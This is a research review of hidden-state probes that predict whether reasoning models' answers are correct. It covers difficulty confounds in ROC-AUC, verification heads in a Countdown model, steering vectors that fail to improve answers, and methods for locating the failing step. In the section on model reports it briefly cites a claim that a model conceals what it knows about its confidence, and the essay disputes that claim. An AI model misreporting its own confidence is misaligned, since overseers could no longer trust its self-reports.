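Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each piece and compare it with the known answer. They then used a probe to predict whether the piece's answer was right from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece, and a linear classifier was often enough.

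Most of the probes had a ROC-AUC above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though that test covered only 104 answers to 25 problems. The probes were also fairly well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was between 1 and 14 percentage points.

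The probes could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For a distilled Llama model on MATH problems, their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at best. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers were right, so a probe that always predicted success would have scored about 77%. Zhang and colleagues weighted the training to compensate for this imbalance, and such weighting tends to lower plain accuracy. ROC-AUC is the fairer measure here, and it also rose towards the end of each piece.

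Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model early, cutting off each trace at the first answer to which the probe gave at least an 85% chance of being right. This saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 80%, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers used a similar number of tokens but gave an accuracy of about 82.5%.

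The experiment shows that an outside program can detect correctness and use it to save computation. The model doesn't act on this information itself, but that doesn't show that the model lacks access to it, since its training gave it little reason to stop early.

The savings may not carry over to harder problems. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup with a distilled Qwen model on AIME 2025, and 57% of the traces exceeded the 10,000-token limit. They also point out that the MATH problems were public before these models existed, so a probe might partly detect remembered answers.

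### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can also perform well without detecting any errors. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that only recognises hard questions will tend to give wrong answers lower scores.

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe ignores the reasoning and gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Its ROC-AUC depends on how it ranks each pair of one right and one wrong answer:

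| Pair | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the easy question, wrong on the hard one | 81 | Right answer |
| Right on the hard question, wrong on the easy one | 1 | Wrong answer |
| Both on the easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Both on the hard question | 9 | Tie |

The probe scores 90 points on 100 pairs, counting each tie as half a point, so its ROC-AUC is 0.90. If we compare only answers to the same question, every pair is a tie and the ROC-AUC drops to 0.50, the same as guessing.

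Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}$$

where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18. If a study collects only one answer per question, λ is zero, and even a very high ROC-AUC can't show that the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

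The effect is large. Bulut found that a measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the trace had a ROC-AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, which is within the range other researchers report for probes. Bulut also reconstructed a probe from an earlier study that predicts success from the first few tokens of a trace. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among responses to the same problem.

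Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, examined the same confound in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules. In the first version of the test, a probe read the model's activations just before the line with the final answer. But in one set of questions, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may only have been checking an existing answer.

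Kirin therefore switched to the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a predictor based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, but a predictor using only prompt length and the number of proof steps scored 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a predictor that combined token probabilities with facts about the question scored 0.681, about as well as the activations at 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

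When answers to the same question were compared, the probe did detect something besides difficulty. Given one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval: 64% to 83%). The signal may reflect haste. It was strongest in pairs where the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one, and a simple classifier given only the words did equally well. On school arithmetic, the probe ranked 53% of the pairs correctly, which is too close to half to count as a signal.

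The same control, comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem, casts doubt on an earlier finding about reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that had a ROC-AUC of 0.852 across problems. Within the same problem, wrong traces did not get higher error scores, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. In four ordinary models, wrong traces did score higher on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations.

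Difficulty could also explain why their probes were poor at choosing between answers. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, picking the answer with the lowest error score out of twelve was right on 62% of the problems, while a majority vote was right on 75%. At least one of the twelve was right on 88%. All twelve answers to a problem share its difficulty, so a probe that mostly measures difficulty can't do much to distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

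### What the model reports

Asking the same Qwen model about its confidence revealed less than probing it. On a scale of 1 to 5, its average confidence was 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. These ratings separated right from wrong traces better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.67, but the probe scored 0.95. Yuan and colleagues say that the model conceals what it knows, but their experiment doesn't distinguish hiding information from being unable to put it into words. The probe was presumably also detecting some of the problems' difficulty.

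Accurate reports would not have been enough to correct the answers. When Yuan and colleagues had the model retry exactly the problems it had got wrong, accuracy rose only from 60% to 61%. The model lacked the ability to improve its answers to these problems.

### Heads that check for the target

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a model acting on its own check. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The trained model writes its attempts in a fixed format. To make 28 from 14, 20 and 40, it works out 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and adds "(not 28)", then carries on until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and adds "(this works)". Because the format is fixed, the researchers knew exactly where each verdict begins.

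In most layers, probes on the activations just before the model's verdict could classify attempts as right or wrong with over 90% accuracy. Adding a probe's vector to the activations could also switch the verdict on a wrong attempt to success, without improving the attempt.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the components that produce the verdict. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reached a right answer, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Most of these heads were in the first half of the network. In later layers, the researchers found vectors that promote words such as "success" or Chinese words for failure.

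To test causation, the researchers switched off some of these components while the model worked on 300 puzzles it had already solved and confirmed. Without the 33 heads, the model almost always failed to recognise a right answer and kept trying other combinations. Switching off just three of them had nearly the same effect. When the researchers instead switched off the later vectors that promote words associated with success, the model became less certain but usually still gave the right verdict.

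So this model acts on its check, which matters for the answer because a model that doesn't recognise 28 will pass over it and never finish. However, the check is a simple comparison between a number the model has just written and one in the prompt. Few tasks state the result in the question, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that 35 is a dead end in the 3-5-7 puzzle until the model had tried the steps after it.

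The heads that attend to the target had a similar role in the base model when it was given a few examples of the format, so Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism. A larger model, a distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters, was harder to disrupt. With 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off, it usually rejected the right answer at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. It evidently has other ways to make the comparison.

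### ChainSearch: is the target still reachable?

To recognise a dead end in advance, a model has to track whether the target can still be reached. Nwadike and colleagues built ChainSearch, a version of Countdown, to study this. Each puzzle has six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and the solver doesn't have to use every number.

They generated the training traces with a modified form of A*, a best-first search that expands the state with the lowest value of

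$$f = g + h$$

where g counts the operations so far and h estimates how much work remains. They based h on the strategies of human players. A program wrote out each search as text, with the word BACK wherever the search returned to an earlier state.

The model had only 3 million parameters and four layers. It first learned to write valid moves from about 7 million random traces, then learned to solve puzzles from about 800,000 A* traces. It learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and solved 71% of the test puzzles.

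Because the model was small, Nwadike and colleagues could probe and steer it at many positions and in every layer. Each state also had an exact label for whether the target could still be reached from it. In the 3-5-7 puzzle, this label would be "unreachable" after 5 × 7 = 35 and "reachable" again once the model backtracked. A separate label recorded whether the final expression was right.

However, the paper's example of an unreachable state is wrong. The search has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It computes 6 × 75 = 450 and then backtracks, and Nwadike and colleagues describe 450 as a dead end. But 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may be only in the illustration, not in the labels. The example also shows that A* can abandon a state that still leads to the target, so a model that imitates A* doesn't learn to backtrack only from dead ends.

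Probes on the activations could predict both labels. For the final answer, their ROC-AUC was above chance early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. By then, anyone who followed the arithmetic could also see whether the search had reached the target. The early signal could partly reflect puzzle difficulty, because there was only one trace per puzzle. Comparing reachable and unreachable states within the same trace would remove that confound.

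#### No direction that reliably helps

Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors in three ways: from the weights of the probes, from the difference between average activations in successful and unsuccessful cases, and by directly optimising vectors to make a correct final expression more likely. If reasoning well corresponded to a single direction in the activations, adding that direction should produce more correct answers.

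None of the vectors consistently improved the model's answers. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, steering attention heads with the difference in averages corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 available heads with the probe's weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Other tests varied the layer, the position in the trace, and the strength and sign of the vector, and steering more often mostly spoiled more answers. The vectors did change the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked.

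With five gains and three losses in 256 puzzles, these tests could not easily distinguish a true improvement of two or three percentage points from chance. But the unsteered model gets about 29% of puzzles wrong, so a vector that reliably corrected its reasoning would have produced a clear improvement.

Unsurprisingly, predicting success is easier than correcting the search. A probe needs only a summary of how the search is going, but a correction requires a particular move, such as multiplying 3 by 7, and a vector that is the same for every puzzle doesn't contain that move. Such a vector could still help by making the model backtrack at the right moment, but this model had learned its timing from A*, which doesn't check whether the target is reachable.

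A differently trained model might connect the two. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the target, so it would reinforce leaving dead ends promptly, at least where tokens are limited. Researchers could test this by training the ChainSearch model further with such a reward, then measuring whether it goes back more selectively and whether steering starts to help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that explicit training in verification makes a model better at checking solutions and at recovering from a corrupted beginning.

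A larger model also has more layers in which to use a signal after computing it. But neither size nor reinforcement learning seems to be enough without the right training. Yuan and colleagues gained at most four percentage points by steering models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a vector for Ouro-RLTT, a model trained with reinforcement learning. None consistently improved its answers, although the tests were small. Steering models with a confidence vector changes when they backtrack, and another vector helped models recover from errors that researchers had inserted. Neither result shows that a model can use such a signal to correct its own errors.

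### Finding the step where a trace fails

A monitor would be more useful if it could locate the failure, because a program could then return to the point just before it and keep the earlier work instead of starting again. In all nine cases where Bulut could make an exact comparison, a model did better by continuing a long partial trace than by starting again with the same total number of tokens, though these traces were already going well.

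Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the failing step in traces from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. To label the steps, they stopped the trace at about every second step, let the model continue 8 or 16 times, and used the share of continuations that ended in a right answer to estimate the chance of success from that point.

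Suppose eight rollouts from each point in a wrong trace give these results:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that succeed | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Best result from here on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The failing step is the first one after which the success rate stays at or below 10%, which here is step 5. Three rollouts succeed after step 4, so the trace had not yet failed at step 3, even though that step looks fatal. The failing step differs from the first incorrect statement in the trace, which the model might correct later.

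Subhnil and colleagues call a wrong trace a capability gap if no point in it, including the start, has a success rate above 10%. They call it a near miss if the rate is still above 10% at the end, because another attempt from there could succeed. More than half of the wrong traces were capability gaps.

Some of these may reflect the 4,096-token limit on rollouts, whereas the original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens. Bulut found that, excluding the easiest problems, one small model solved none from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192. A model that runs out of tokens on a problem with a long solution can therefore appear to lack the capability to solve it.

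#### Which errors a probe misses

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

At a 50% cutoff, the probe wrongly accepted 47% of the larger model's near misses, but about 80% of its capability gaps and 82% of the traces with a failing step. The probe may partly measure how settled the model is on its answer. In a near miss, the model could still reach a different answer, while after a fatal error it may settle firmly on the wrong one. A second probe on the same activations, trained on the rollout results, ranked near misses above traces with a failing step. The activations therefore contain information about both confidence and the chance of recovery, and a probe's training affects which it detects.

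#### Worse than a rule of thumb

To judge how well probes locate the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues compared them with a rule that uses only a trace's length and always picks the point the same fraction of the way through. This rule does quite well because failures tend to come late in a trace. In half of the smaller model's traces with a failing step, the failure came more than 70% of the way through.

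The rule came within two steps of the failure in 46.9% of these traces. A probe trained to locate the failing step came that close in 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one version of the experiment but had no clear lead in another. For the larger model, a probe that estimates the chance of success after each step did worse than the rule.

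A search that used the stored rollouts instead of a probe came within two steps of the failure in 80.4% of traces. It needed rollouts from only 6.6 points per trace on average. The same rollouts had defined the failing steps, so this isn't an independent test. Running new rollouts would also take far more compute than using a probe.

The activations may still contain the information despite the poor results. For about half of the traces, the activations used to represent the last step came from an earlier one. The labels were also noisy. Two sets of rollouts disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of the 815 traces that one set had marked as having a failing step. For now, a probe can give some warning that an answer is wrong, but anyone repairing the trace still needs rollouts to find where to start.

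### When checking helps

Self-checks work best when there is already an answer to examine. The Countdown model had a finished attempt to compare with its target, and Zhang and colleagues' probes were most accurate at the answer itself. Before an answer exists, much of what a probe can detect is the difficulty of the question. This can still help decide where to use more computation, but the advantage may be short-lived. Once Kirin had four complete responses to a question, the early probe gave no measurable improvement to a predictor that already used how often the responses agreed, their length and probabilities, and a few facts about the question.

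A probe applied later in a response can help a user decide which answers to trust. When Kirin discarded the 30% of answers the probe rated least reliable just before the final-answer line, 92.6% of the rest were correct. Using surface features of the text to choose which answers to discard gave 88.4%. The gain comes entirely from leaving out doubtful answers.

Whether a model can detect its errors also depends on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. In such tasks, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may be hard to solve but easy to check once completed. Open-ended questions may have no agreed test of a right answer, in which case researchers also lack the labels they need to train or evaluate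 a probe. The evidence from probes comes almost entirely from questions with checkable answers.

Probes also become less reliable on unfamiliar problems. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH worked just as well on the easier GSM8K, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83. On AIME the ROC-AUC fell to 0.76, and the probe's predicted success rates were off by an average of 28 percentage points. On logic puzzles the ROC-AUC was only 0.63. A threshold chosen on familiar problems could therefore be badly wrong on new ones. These figures are for an external probe, though, and a model's own checks might transfer better or worse.

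Even on familiar, checkable problems, a check adds little if it repeats the error in the original solution. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a verifier as

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

This is approximately how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

The confusion tables in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) show how much this gain can vary among models trained to check themselves. On MATH-500, the 70-billion-parameter model got 385 of 500 first answers right and accepted all of them, but it also accepted 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Its accepted answers were therefore right 79.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for all its answers, a gain of 2.4 points. The 8-billion-parameter model got only 295 first answers right, but it accepted 266 of these and only 70 of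 its 205 wrong ones, so its gain was about 20 points.

Lu and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from a different family checked them, and the benefit was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar. One reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves while solving, which leaves fewer errors for another check by the same model to find. Words associated with self-verification appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models.

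A model may also miss its own errors because it has the same blind spots when checking as when solving. But a lenient verifier would miss them too, because it accepts everyone's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates the two explanations. Every model judges every model's wrong answers without being told which model wrote them, and the analysis adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how readily other models accept each model's errors. If a verifier is still more likely to accept its own errors after that, the solution and the check are not independent. The cause could be a shared gap in knowledge or merely a familiar style of answer.

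The check in Countdown largely avoids this problem, because the model can compare 28 with the target without relying on the search that produced 28. But if a model misreads a question and rereads its solution with the same misunderstanding, its check depends on the original mistake, and writing "Wait" more often doesn't change that.
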